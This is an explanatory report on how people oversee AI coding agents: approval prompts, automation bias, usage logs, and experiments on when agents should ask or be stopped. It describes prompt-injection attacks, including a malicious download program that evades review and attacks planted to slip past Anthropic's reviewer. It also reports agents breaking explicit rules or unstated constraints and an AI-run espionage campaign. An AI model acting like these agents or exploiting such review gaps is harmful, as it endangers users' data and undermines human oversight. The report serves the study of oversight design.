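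*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews studies of people who supervise machines that usually work. People become complacent when other tasks compete for their attention, as when a developer is trying to finish a program while an agent asks for permission. Complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone does not overcome it. The review also found that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong.

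*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists some obvious remedies that have failed in visual search, where people miss targets more often when they are rare. Making people wait before answering did not eliminate this effect. Neither showing them which parts of the image they had skipped nor filming them reduced it. A compulsory pause before people can click "approve" might therefore achieve little.

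Planting extra targets did help. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to find a letter T among Ls, with a T present in a tenth of the ordinary trials. Adding 50 trials with feedback made the students better at finding these rare Ts, whether a T was present in half of the added trials or in all of them. Airports do something similar by projecting images of weapons into scans of real bags. In a further experiment with two targets, T and O, the benefit depended on how often the planted letter matched the one people were looking for. If a company planted fake dangerous commands among the prompts, developers might get better at spotting commands of the same kind but no better at spotting others.

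### How far to trust the trial

Anthropic designed, paid for and published the comparison, and had a commercial interest in the result. It says auto mode users at its business customers complete about 25 percent more pull requests. An outside vendor recorded the answers, which makes simple misreporting less likely, but Anthropic doesn't explain how it selected the commands. If they resembled the examples it had used to develop the reviewer, the 89 percent would be too high. The 17 percent miss rate on real cases is somewhat reassuring because it isn't far from the trial's 11 percent.

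The testers also had no stake in the code. A developer whose own shop might lose its orders would presumably read a deletion command more carefully than someone working in a disposable environment, and would know which database was live. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which ought to have made them more careful than usual. It is hard to say which effect is larger. With a gap of 75 percentage points, real developers could do considerably better than the testers and still miss more than the reviewer.

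The result does not extend to people who check every command properly. In the engineering post, Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for them, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. The trial measures how people respond to permission prompts in practice, which is probably what a company needs to know when choosing a default.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that it would still have let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands. If an agent kept attempting equally dangerous commands, each with an independent 11 percent chance of passing, there would be about a 30 percent chance that one got through before three blocks in a row returned control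 to the user.

Willison worries less about accidents than about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, to test 72 such attacks ten times each, and none succeeded against three of Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. The reviewer accounts for little of that result, because only 0.09 percent succeeded on average against the latest models in bypass mode, which has no reviewer. The reviewer was less reliable against attacks designed to get past it. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work, and the reviewer missed 12 percent of them at first and 7 percent after Anthropic improved it.

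Willison wants more independent confirmation and describes an attack that he thinks no version of auto mode could stop. A software package's instructions tell the agent to download model files before running the tests, but the download program is malicious and sends out all the data it can find. To the reviewer, as to a human, the command looks ordinary and fits the user's request. Willison therefore prefers to limit what the agent can reach, as withholding the password to the shop's live database does, so that a wrong approval does little harm no matter who reviews the command.

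### Where "one in three" comes from

The blog post *HITL Approval Patterns for AI Agent Tool Calls* (Ganglani, 2026) gives a much lower figure for human error, saying that people miss about a third of risky commands at approval prompts. The figure comes from a browser game in which players approved or refused an agent's commands under time pressure. The game's author reports the results in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, using data from more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions.

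The results of the game and Anthropic's trial are compatible. About 34 percent of the commands in the game were threats, and players knew to look for them. Anthropic's testers each saw one threat, during other work and without warning. Research on rare targets predicts far more misses in the trial, but the two also differed in their commands, participants and time available, so nobody can say how much of the gap is due to rarity. Scalex.dev itself warns that threats are much rarer in ordinary work. For a developer at work, the trial's 86 percent is probably closer to the truth than the game's one third.

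The game does show which commands people misjudge. Players missed 12 percent of the obviously destructive commands but 35 percent of those that accessed files such as stored passwords. They most often missed "npm run analyze" (65 percent), which runs whatever script the project has stored under that name. The agent's log, just above the prompt, showed that the script would send data to an outside server. Players also refused many harmless commands, including 45 percent of requests to clear out a folder of old build files. Thirty-five percent of players caught every threat, but only 21 percent did so while refusing at most a fifth of the safe commands.

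Some of the answers counted as errors may be defensible. Players split almost evenly over a command that displays the settings file of the user's terminal, which is harmless unless the user keeps passwords there. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, three AI models playing reviewers of different temperaments labelled 125 actions. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 of them safe, and the cautious one only 45. Ganglani concludes that people should approve limited permissions that expire after a short time, with a preview of what will run. The preview would at least have shown the contents of "analyze" in the prompt.

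### Whether rules should require approval

Since people approve almost everything, a law requiring them to approve every action might add delay without adding much safety. The main European rule, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems, stop them, and disregard or reverse their output, but not that they approve every action. The Act usually wouldn't class an ordinary coding agent as high-risk, so Article 14 wouldn't apply to it. An amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 or August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

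The Act also expects overseers to stay alert to automation bias. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right that instructions do not prevent this bias, companies will have to change the work itself rather than just tell people to watch for it.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) goes further than the Act in rejecting approval of every action. The report has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its principle on human oversight is based on the view that approving each action "becomes impossible" as agents carry out longer chains of them. People should instead decide at chosen points, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is, and can relax the requirements for agents that have proved reliable. Singapore's own framework for agents lists high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual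 behaviour and limits set by the user as reasons to ask for approval.

This depends heavily on somebody's judgement of which actions are risky. It also assumes that past reliability predicts future safety, which is hard to check when the worst actions are rare. If an agent takes 1,000 actions without a disaster, its true rate of disasters could still be as high as about one in 300.

Anthropic has made a related argument against rules that require approval of every action. In a commentary that agrees, *The human in the loop illusion*, Resilient Cyber presents the company's data as evidence that users gradually shift to monitoring and intervening even when a product asks them to approve each step. Experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often. Anthropic would benefit from a rule that left such choices to companies, but its trial supports the narrower claim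 that clicking "approve" is poor evidence of oversight.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) agree that people approve without looking, but blame the design of the agents. An agent produces more material than anyone can follow, then asks someone who has lost track of what it is doing to make a decision. The more work people hand over, the less they practise the skills they would need to catch its mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues take this last point from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who called it an irony of automation in 1983.

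The paper also describes how careless approval could reinforce itself. Developers often train AI systems on signals of user approval. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training may reward agents for writing confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which makes users even less careful the next time. This is plausible, but the paper is a position paper and does not show it happening in any deployed agent.

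Some of their remedies resemble what auto mode already does, such as automatic checks and limits within which the agent can act freely. Others would require more of the user. People could record their own judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation, review a completed batch of related actions together, or regularly do the work without AI. Companies could rotate reviewers, enforce breaks, and plant known errors to find out who is still paying attention. Anthropic's trial suggests that breaks alone would have limited use, since detection was already poor at the start of a session.

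Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a plan, and that agents are changing too fast for habits to catch up. They also consider the objection that better explanations will solve the problem, and answer that people rarely read explanations closely and may trust a wrong action more because it came with one. The game partly supports this, as most players approved "analyze" with the incriminating script on the screen.

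The disagreement with Anthropic is mostly about what to do with the attention that auto mode saves. If developers use it to review plans and finished changes, they may oversee the agent better than they did by clicking through prompts. If they stop following the work, they will be poorly prepared when auto mode blocks three actions in a row and returns the decision to them. The trial can't show which will happen, because it measured single commands and not how months of auto mode affect people. Users also have to accept the remedies that demand more thought. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance, and half of Claude Code's command-line users had already written rules to suppress the prompts.

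## How often people step in: records of real coding sessions

Users who stop approving each action can still watch an agent, interrupt it, or correct it once it stops. Usage records show how often they do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on two sets of records. One comes from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions, though nearly all the work is programming. The other comes from Anthropic's public API, which customers use to connect Claude models to their own software. API traffic covers thousands of customers and many kinds of work, but Anthropic can't reliably link separate requests into sessions, so it sampled about a million individual actions and assessed them one at a time.

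### The length of a turn

In the Claude Code records, the median turn length was about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. The longest turns changed far more: the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, possibly because the number of users doubled and their work became more varied. If everyone had the same share of long turns, someone with 20 turns a day would exceed the 99.9th percentile about once every seven weeks.

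Turn length rose gradually, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users were learning to trust the agent with larger jobs, and that existing models could already have worked alone for longer than people let them. But turn length is a crude measure of independence. A faster model finishes the same job in less time, so an agent could do more between messages without its turns getting longer.

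People are giving agents larger jobs. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work, and had a model estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of individual users who sent at least one request for more than eight hours of work rose from 2.1 percent in December 2025 to 25.6 percent in May 2026. Within OpenAI, employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent turns a day, which is equivalent to three agents working around the clock and is more than one person could watch as it happens.

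### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

In the February study, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent among people with about 10 sessions.

Both can rise together because interrupting partly takes the place of approving. Suppose the agent tries something wrong in one turn out of ten. A newcomer who approves every action can refuse the wrong one before it starts, and then has nothing to interrupt. An experienced user who has turned off approval prompts has to stop the agent while it works. They may correct the same number of mistakes, but the experienced user interrupts more.

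Anthropic concludes that experienced users are still monitoring the agent. The averages don't fully support this, since they would look the same if some experienced users interrupted constantly while others turned off the approval prompts and did something else. Experienced users may also take on harder jobs, which need more correction. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have worked differently from the start. The approval figures predate August 2026, when Claude Code stopped asking for approval by default.

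The API records show a similar shift as tasks get harder. A person was involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, and in 67 percent on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Both percentages are probably too high, because the model that labelled the actions sometimes marked a person as involved when no one was.

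### What the stops are for

Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32 percent of them, the person was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, the person had received enough help to continue alone (7 percent), wanted to take the next step themselves (7 percent) or had changed their requirements (5 percent). People seem to interrupt mainly to steer the agent. None of these reasons, which account for about two-thirds of interruptions, was to stop the agent from doing damage, although some of the corrections may have done that too.

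The agent's own stops look similar. In 35 percent of them, Claude offered the user a choice between approaches. It also stopped to gather diagnostic information or test results (21 percent), to clarify a vague request (13 percent), to ask for passwords or other access (12 percent) and to get approval (11 percent). The answers can carry more information than a reply to a permission prompt. A choice among three equally likely approaches carries about 1.6 bits, roughly eight times the maximum for the average permission prompt.

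On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. When the agent asks a question, the person doesn't have to notice the problem first, which removes one of the delays in the timing condition. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments.

Among Anthropic's own employees, interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) had already reported that the number of actions the agent took before it needed human input rose from about 10 to about 20 in the six months to August. The cause is harder to identify, because the models, the product and the choice of tasks all changed. The doubling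 also applies only to the hardest tasks, whereas the average number of interventions appears to cover sessions of every difficulty. Testing whether the same job needed less steering in December than in August would have required giving the agent that job in both months.

### Logs from other companies and from the public

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt set off about ten actions on average.

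Three other sets of logs allow a comparison. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) samples June 2026 records from GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, with 3.2 million users in the data. *87% Agent, 13% Human* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises those figures per session. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) is a public release of records from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex in their daily work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public collection, with almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. Its latest version runs to September 2026.

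| Source | Agents | Prompts per session | Actions per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Code | about 4 | about 10 |
| Vaughan | GitHub Copilot | 6.1 (median 3) | 7.1 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Claude Code and Codex | 9.2 (median 1) | 10.8 (median 2) |
| Baumann and colleagues | mostly Claude Code | about 13 | 8.7 |

The last column for Copilot and SWE-chat is actions divided by prompts. The number of prompts per session varies a lot, partly because a session lasts as long as the user keeps using the same conversation. Actions per prompt vary much less, with every average between 7 and 11, even though the products and users differ.

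The typical prompt leads to far fewer actions than the average of ten. In the TraceLab records, half of the requests led to two actions or fewer, one in ten led to at least 30, and one in a hundred led to at least 113. In Anthropic's June study, about 2 percent of sessions averaged more than 100 actions per prompt. A developer can easily follow what happens after most prompts, but the few very long turns are hard to follow and contain a large share of the actions.

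Zhu and colleagues found that the agent was waiting for the user's next message during 92 percent of the elapsed time in sessions. Much of that time came from sessions left open overnight or longer, but the figure is still 64 percent if each wait counts for at most an hour. People therefore have much more control over when the next turn starts than over what happens during it.

### Corrections after the turn

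In SWE-chat, users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5 percent of turns. In about 46 percent of prompts, they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something was broken. The model that labelled these prompts agreed with human judges on 79 of 100 test cases, so the true share could be several points higher or lower, but users clearly objected after a turn much more often than they interrupted one.

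The short turns probably explain much of this. The median turn in SWE-chat lasted about 20 seconds. A user who waits for such a turn to end wastes at most that much of the agent's work, and can see the whole result before commenting. At the 99.9th percentile, turns lasted 55 minutes, so waiting could waste most of an hour. Interrupting is therefore worthwhile mainly in long turns, or when the agent is about to do something the user cannot reverse.

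Users also tend to interrupt when Claude Code has finished a plan and is about to start on it. At that point it uses a tool to leave planning mode. That tool makes up 0.1 percent of all actions in SWE-chat but 14.7 percent of the last actions before an interruption. This fits the high rejection rate for plans in Anthropic's data.

SWE-chat found that Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3 percent of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Anthropic found the reverse, and Baumann and colleagues call the difference surprising. It may come partly from what counts as a question. Their example of a clarification uses Claude Code's dedicated question tool, and a question at the end of an ordinary reply might not count. The rate also varied with the kind of work. Agents asked in 6.8 percent of turns when the user wanted code written or changed, and in 2.7 percent when the user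 wanted an explanation or a test. Until someone applies one definition to both sets of records, it is hard to say how much human steering comes at the agent's request.

The SWE-chat developers aren't typical either. About 16 percent of the sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool. *AgentLogs* (2026), a separate collection of agent records, notes that SWE-chat also leans toward successful outcomes, because a session enters the data only if the developer saves its log with the code. Developers who gave up in frustration are therefore missing, and they may have had to step in most.

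Some products leave less room for interruptions. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) describes a version of Copilot that runs on GitHub's servers. A developer assigns it a task, and it works through it and opens a proposed change. To ask for something different, the developer tags the agent in a comment, which starts a new session. The study counts these comments as human interventions, so nearly all the steering it records happens between sessions.

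### Who makes the decisions

In its June study, Anthropic examined who made the decisions in each session, which a count of prompts doesn't show. It had a model list the meaningful decisions and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) and 20 percent of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run). In the online shop, the developer would choose the tax rule and the agent would choose where in the code to put it.

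Claude took more actions per prompt when users left more of the planning to it. It took about eight actions per turn in sessions where the user made over 80 percent of the execution decisions, and about sixteen where Claude made over 80 percent of the planning decisions. These percentages count all decisions equally, although one choice about a tax rule can matter more than fifty choices about which file to use.

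The same division of labour can serve harmful projects. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected that September. Breached.company's *Anthropic exposes first AI-orchestrated cyber espionage* quotes Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people needed at perhaps four to six critical decision points in each hacking campaign. The estimate is rough and presumably leaves out the preparation. Still, a few decisions can direct a great deal of work, so a low number of interventions doesn't show that the work is harmless.

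### Whether better instructions can replace frequent ones

If a detailed instruction settles many later choices, people who give better instructions should need to give fewer of them. Anthropic's June study offers some support for this. A model rated each user's expertise in the task, partly by how precise their instructions were. Each prompt from a novice led to about five actions, and each prompt from an expert led to about twelve. At those rates, a job of 60 actions would take a novice twelve prompts and an expert five.

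Experts also got better results. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the user achieved their aim and the record had firm evidence of it, such as passing tests. Novices reached this standard in 15 percent of sessions, while users rated intermediate or higher reached it in 28 to 33 percent. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code written 19 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else.

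But experts and novices do different work. After adjusting for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model, Anthropic found 9 percent more actions per prompt for each step up the five-point expertise scale. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that makes a difference of about 41 percent (1.09⁴ ≈ 1.41), compared with 140 percent in the raw figures. With a 41 percent difference, a job that takes a novice twelve prompts would take an expert eight or nine.

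Better instructions may not explain even the smaller difference. Someone who knows the subject also notices mistakes sooner and knows which jobs the agent can handle. The ratings could also be partly circular, because the model rated expertise from the same transcript, including whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A session that happened to go smoothly could make its user look more expert. A fairer test would give people the same task, randomly assign some to write detailed instructions first, and count how often each group had to step in afterwards.

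For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 coding sessions, including some from SWE-chat. They used a model to find 16,118 breakdowns in which a developer objected to what the agent had done. In 27 percent of these, the agent had misread what the developer wanted, and in 44 percent of those misreadings the request had left out something important. One agent, for example, took "pagination" to mean endless scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages. A fuller request might therefore have prevented about 12 percent of all breakdowns (44 percent of 27 percent).

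In 38 percent of breakdowns, the agent broke an explicit rule, and in 74 percent of those cases it had simply failed to follow the instruction. These cases made up about 28 percent of all breakdowns, more than twice the 12 percent that came from misreading an incomplete request. The developer had already given the agent the information, so giving it more in advance would not obviously have helped, and someone still had to check whether the agent was following the instruction.

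People also learn what they want by seeing what the agent produces, as the shop developer did with the tax question. In the Codex records, the first message in a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for work that would take a person over an hour. Johnston and colleagues infer that users start with the broadest request and then refine it. The long first message reduces the number of later ones, but some are still needed.

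A Codex "skill" is a stored set of directions for a recurring job, such as a team's rules for writing reports. The share of weekly users who used at least one skill rose from 5.4 percent on 1 March 2026 to 26.6 percent on 11 June. Someone may spend an afternoon writing a skill that hundreds of later sessions use, and a count of prompts includes none of that effort. Human input may therefore have fallen less than it appears, because some of it was given earlier or by someone else.

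### Asking only about irreversible actions

To prevent damage, a person could approve only the agent's irreversible actions and let it do the rest on its own. About 0.8 percent of the actions sampled from Anthropic's API records, or one in 125, appeared irreversible (for example, sending an email to a customer). At ten actions per prompt and four prompts per session, the agent would need roughly one approval every three sessions, compared with 40 per session if every action needed one.

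This estimate is optimistic, because something has to recognise the irreversible actions before they happen. Suppose an automated reviewer recognises 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. Out of 1,000 actions, 8 are irreversible. The reviewer flags about 7 of those and about 10 of the others, so the person is asked about one action in 58, and more than half of the questions are unnecessary. About one action in every 1,250 is irreversible and still goes ahead without the person being asked. The person may also fail to read these rare questions carefully, given that most testers in Anthropic's trial approved the dangerous command even early in a session.

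Approvals of this kind would also do little to steer the agent. Tang and colleagues found that 90.5 percent of breakdowns required extra effort from the developer or reduced their trust, without doing irreversible damage. The exact share is uncertain because the model's severity ratings matched experts' ratings only 64 percent of the time, but developers would still need to make most of the corrections in these records.

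The 0.8 percent figure comes from API traffic that Claude labeled, judging each action from its context. The context was often not enough to tell whether an action was real or part of a test, and for privacy reasons Anthropic's researchers could not check the labels against the underlying conversations. Software made up nearly half of the sample, and because Anthropic sampled actions rather than jobs, long programming tasks with hundreds of small edits weigh heavily in the result. An agent that answers customers' emails takes an irreversible action every time it sends a reply, so if it had to ask before each one, it would ask far more often than once in 125 actions.

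## Choosing the moment: experiments on when an agent should ask or be stopped

An agent that asks only before irreversible actions may never ask about a wrong tax rule, because code edits are reversible. A better policy is to ask when the expected loss a question would prevent outweighs the delay and the demand on the person's attention.

### The ask-or-act rule

The rule comes from research at Microsoft on assistants for office software. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that read an email and estimated the probability that its recipient wanted to schedule something. LookOut then opened the calendar, asked the user, or did nothing, depending on which had the highest expected utility (the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities).

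Suppose a coding agent is tidying the online shop's files and finds a folder of old reports. Let *p* be the probability that the developer wants the folder deleted. If so, deleting it saves the developer 20 minutes. If not, restoring it takes 180 minutes. A question costs 2 minutes of attention and waiting, and the developer always answers correctly. The expected savings, in minutes, are

act: 20p − 180(1 − p)

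ask: 20p − 2

do nothing: 0.

Asking is better than doing nothing when *p* is above 10 percent and better than acting when *p* is below 98.9 percent, so the agent should act without asking only when it is almost certain. If the developer is concentrating on something else and a question takes up 10 minutes of their time, the range for asking shrinks to between 50 and 94 percent. To avoid interrupting people, Horvitz had LookOut wait before offering help, and wait longer after a long email, because people wanted to finish reading first.

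The value of asking also depends on how carefully the person answers. Suppose the developer approves every deletion they want but refuses only 13.6 percent of the ones they don't, the rate at which testers in Anthropic's trial refused dangerous commands. With 2-minute questions, asking is the best choice only when *p* is between about 90 and 92 percent. Below that range the agent should leave the folder alone, and above it the agent may as well delete it without asking.

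The calculation is simple, but the agent first has to estimate *p* and how bad each outcome would be. LookOut learned to estimate one probability from about 1,000 emails already sorted into relevant and irrelevant. A coding agent constantly faces new kinds of decisions, and often has no estimate of how much harm a mistake would do.

### Whether people agree on the moment

One alternative is a monitor that copies human judgement about when to step in, but this works only if people agree. Modgil (2026) tested whether they do in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*. Three annotators read the same 56 actions by a Claude-based agent, taken from a recorded run on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs used to test coding agents. Following the same written instructions, they marked where someone should have told the agent to pause, reconsider its approach,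 or say what was unclear.

The three annotators marked 8, 6 and 15 of the 56 actions as places to step in, and no action was marked by all three. Krippendorff's alpha for their choices was 0.047, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The two who agreed most had three actions in common, when chance would give about one. One annotator had originally marked 53 of the 56 actions as needing clarification and had to start again with clearer instructions.

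Three people and one record are too few to show how much people disagree in general. People may also find it easier to judge a single proposed action than to pick a moment in a long run. In *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), three computer science students judged 156 short scenarios, each with one proposed action, and their agreement on whether the agent should go ahead was 0.54. If single actions are easier to judge, that favours attaching questions to particular actions over having a monitor look for the moment a run goes wrong.

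Modgil compared the annotators' marks with four kinds of automatic trigger:

- a program that models emotions, and fires when its estimate of the agent's "frustration" or confusion gets too high
- the same estimates combined with patterns in the actions, such as repeating a failed command
- a search for telltale wording in the agent's reasoning, such as hedging or signs of going in circles
- a language model that judges each action using the annotators' instructions.

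None of them matched the annotators well. The first kind fired on 39 to 83 percent of actions across five runs, because its frustration score rose early and stayed at the maximum. The paper originally attributed this to agents showing no sign of recovering from difficulty, but an erratum withdraws that explanation. The code that should have lowered the score over time never ran, and none of the program's rules could register a recovery. The firing rates are still correct, but they reflect these faults rather than the agents' behavior.

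For the language models, Modgil used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of the monitor's marks that were right) and recall (the share of the annotator's marks that the monitor found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

For example, GPT-5.4 marked 8 actions for a pause and the annotator marked 4, but only one action was marked by both. That gives a precision of 1/8 and a recall of 1/4, so F1 is 0.17. The paper's abstract gives a range of about 0.17 to 0.40 for the stronger models, but the scores in its results table run from 0.09 to 0.22. These scores are hardly better than chance. In two cases a model marked 18 actions for reconsideration where the annotator had marked 5. Eighteen random marks would match 1.6 of the 5 on average, and the models matched one in one case and two in the other. Even the two annotators who agreed most would score only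 0.43 against each other if the type of intervention is ignored.

A smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, never recommended intervening. Modgil calls this deference to the agent, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause. The model's instructions were to make intervention the exception, and if only 8 of 56 actions need intervention, a judge that never recommends it is right about 86 percent of the time. More context helped the full-size GPT-5.4, which almost never recommended intervening when given only the agent's last three thoughts but did so on 14 to 32 percent of actions when given the whole run so far. Claude recommended intervening in both conditions.

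Another way to test a monitor is to see whether the agent's work improves, which doesn't require people to agree on anything. The monitor in *Your Agent Has a Genome* (Deng, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into exploring, executing, planning and verifying, and sends the agent a correction when it detects a risky sequence, such as planning, exploring and planning again. After Deng installed the monitor, the success rate rose by 6.2 percentage points and the agent used 44 percent less text per task. But the tasks before and after were different. The success rates also work out to only 12 failures in 101 tasks before and 14 in 246 after, so the improvement could be due to chance.

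### Models that step in too early

Language models can also intervene far too readily. In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) had people and models watch a small language model solve problems. Each watcher read the small model's reasoning 50 characters at a time and could step in once with a message. On 30 brain teasers, people stepped in on 74 percent of trials and the models on 94 percent. On average, people stepped in about 74 percent of the way through the reasoning, and the models about 24 percent. In a larger test that added mathematics and debugging, two of the four models typically stepped in before seeing 100 characters.

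The solver would have got 24 of the 30 brain teasers wrong, so the lower human rate isn't necessarily better. The models missed fewer of these failures than people did, but raised about twice as many false alarms. The reported averages imply that the models stepped in on nearly all of the 24, and people on about 83 percent. On the six that the solver would have got right, the models stepped in 72 percent of the time and people 37 percent.

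The models became much more selective when they saw the complete reasoning and learned whether the answer was right. They then stepped in on less than 3 percent of the problems the solver had got right, across all three kinds of problem. The share of interventions that turned a right answer into a wrong one fell from 5.4 to 1.2 percent. Telling the models to intervene only if truly necessary made little difference. An automated overseer can't see the final result while the agent is still working, but evidence such as test results partway through a job would probably help it more than an instruction to be patient.

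The experiment was about tutoring, where waiting gives a student the chance to learn. An agent's user usually just wants the job done, so stepping in early could save work. But a false alarm still takes attention, and people would soon learn to ignore an overseer that interrupts most of the runs that are going well.

### What a few questions buy

Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system for web tasks, lets a person edit the agent's plan, answer its questions and take over. *Magentic-UI* (2025) reports a test of the system on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. The system answered 30.3 percent correctly on its own and 51.9 percent with help from a simulated user, a language model that had human-written notes on how to solve each question. It asked for help on 10 percent of the questions, an average of 1.1 times each, or about 18 requests in total.

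Those questions can't explain the whole improvement, which came to about 35 tasks. The simulated user also commented on the plans, and in 18 percent of tasks it supplied the final answer after the system had failed to give one. When a stronger model played the user but had no notes, the success rate was 42.6 percent. The study therefore suggests that an informed helper is useful, but it doesn't show that one question every ten tasks is enough.

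In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) better isolated the effect of asking questions. They removed details from 500 software bug reports and let agents question a simulated user who had the full version. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 percent of the success rate it had with the full reports, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54 percent of its own. For the model that gained most, asking questions raised the success rate by 74 percent over its rate with the shortened reports alone.

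However, the researchers required the models to ask questions, because they rarely did so otherwise. The quality of the questions also varied. Llama asked which files to change in 30 percent of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 12 percent, although an agent can find this out by searching the code. Qwen 3 Coder often asked for the location and then searched for it anyway.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent decide when to ask. Each of its 300 programming and database tasks has three to five gaps, such as a missing value or two contradictory requirements, and the agent can't pass without resolving all of them. A simulated human answers only questions that address one of the gaps. An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80 percent but a precision of 8 percent, so its F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.145.

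In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed or blurred the goal, the context or the constraints in 48 tasks and ran each version on 20 combinations of model and surrounding software. They estimated the value of answering the agents' questions without answering any, by replacing each run that contained a question with the same agent's results on the complete task.

| Test | No answers | Agent may ask | Everything stated at the start | Questions asked |
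|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Magentic-UI*, informed user | 30.3% | 51.9% | not tested | about 0.1 per task |
| Trinh and colleagues, databases | 5% or less | 39.3% | 90.7% | at least 4 per task |
| Trinh and colleagues, programming | 5% or less | 9.4% | 69.1% | at least 5 per task |
| Huang and colleagues, goal missing | 12.5% | 36.6% (estimate) | 76.5% | in about 14% of runs |
| Huang and colleagues, constraints missing | 0% | 3.2% (estimate) | 76.5% | in about 14% of runs |

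The rows from Trinh and colleagues are for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the best results in both kinds of task. In these rows, a task counts as solved if one of three attempts succeeded, and the question counts are rough estimates from precision and recall. The 14 percent for *AM-Bench* is an average over all the incomplete versions of its tasks.

Success in Trinh's test is low partly because a single missed gap can fail a task. On the database tasks, Opus found 61 percent of the gaps. If a task has four gaps and an agent has an independent 61 percent chance of finding each, it will find all four only 14 percent of the time. Real work may be more forgiving, since a program with one wrong detail can still be useful. The test also shows why people can't simply answer every question at the start. When Opus had to ask its questions before exploring the database, it found only 11 percent of the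 gaps.

The constraint results in *AM-Bench* matter most for preventing damage. When agents weren't told the restrictions, they completed 77.5 percent of tasks, slightly more than with full information, but broke a restriction in every task they completed. The test's design partly explains the violations, since an agent can hardly obey a rule it hasn't been told. But an agent can carry on without knowing about a prohibition, so it has less reason to ask than when it lacks a goal, which often leaves it stuck. People therefore can't rely on an agent to ask about rules they forgot to state.

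Training can improve an agent's questions. Trinh and colleagues gave a model 0.3 points for each question that addressed a new gap and took away 0.1 for each useless one. With these rewards and penalties, a question is worth asking if it has more than a 25 percent chance of being useful, a simple form of the ask-or-act rule. The model also earned points for the share of gaps it found. After training, it asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks.

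### Questions nobody needed

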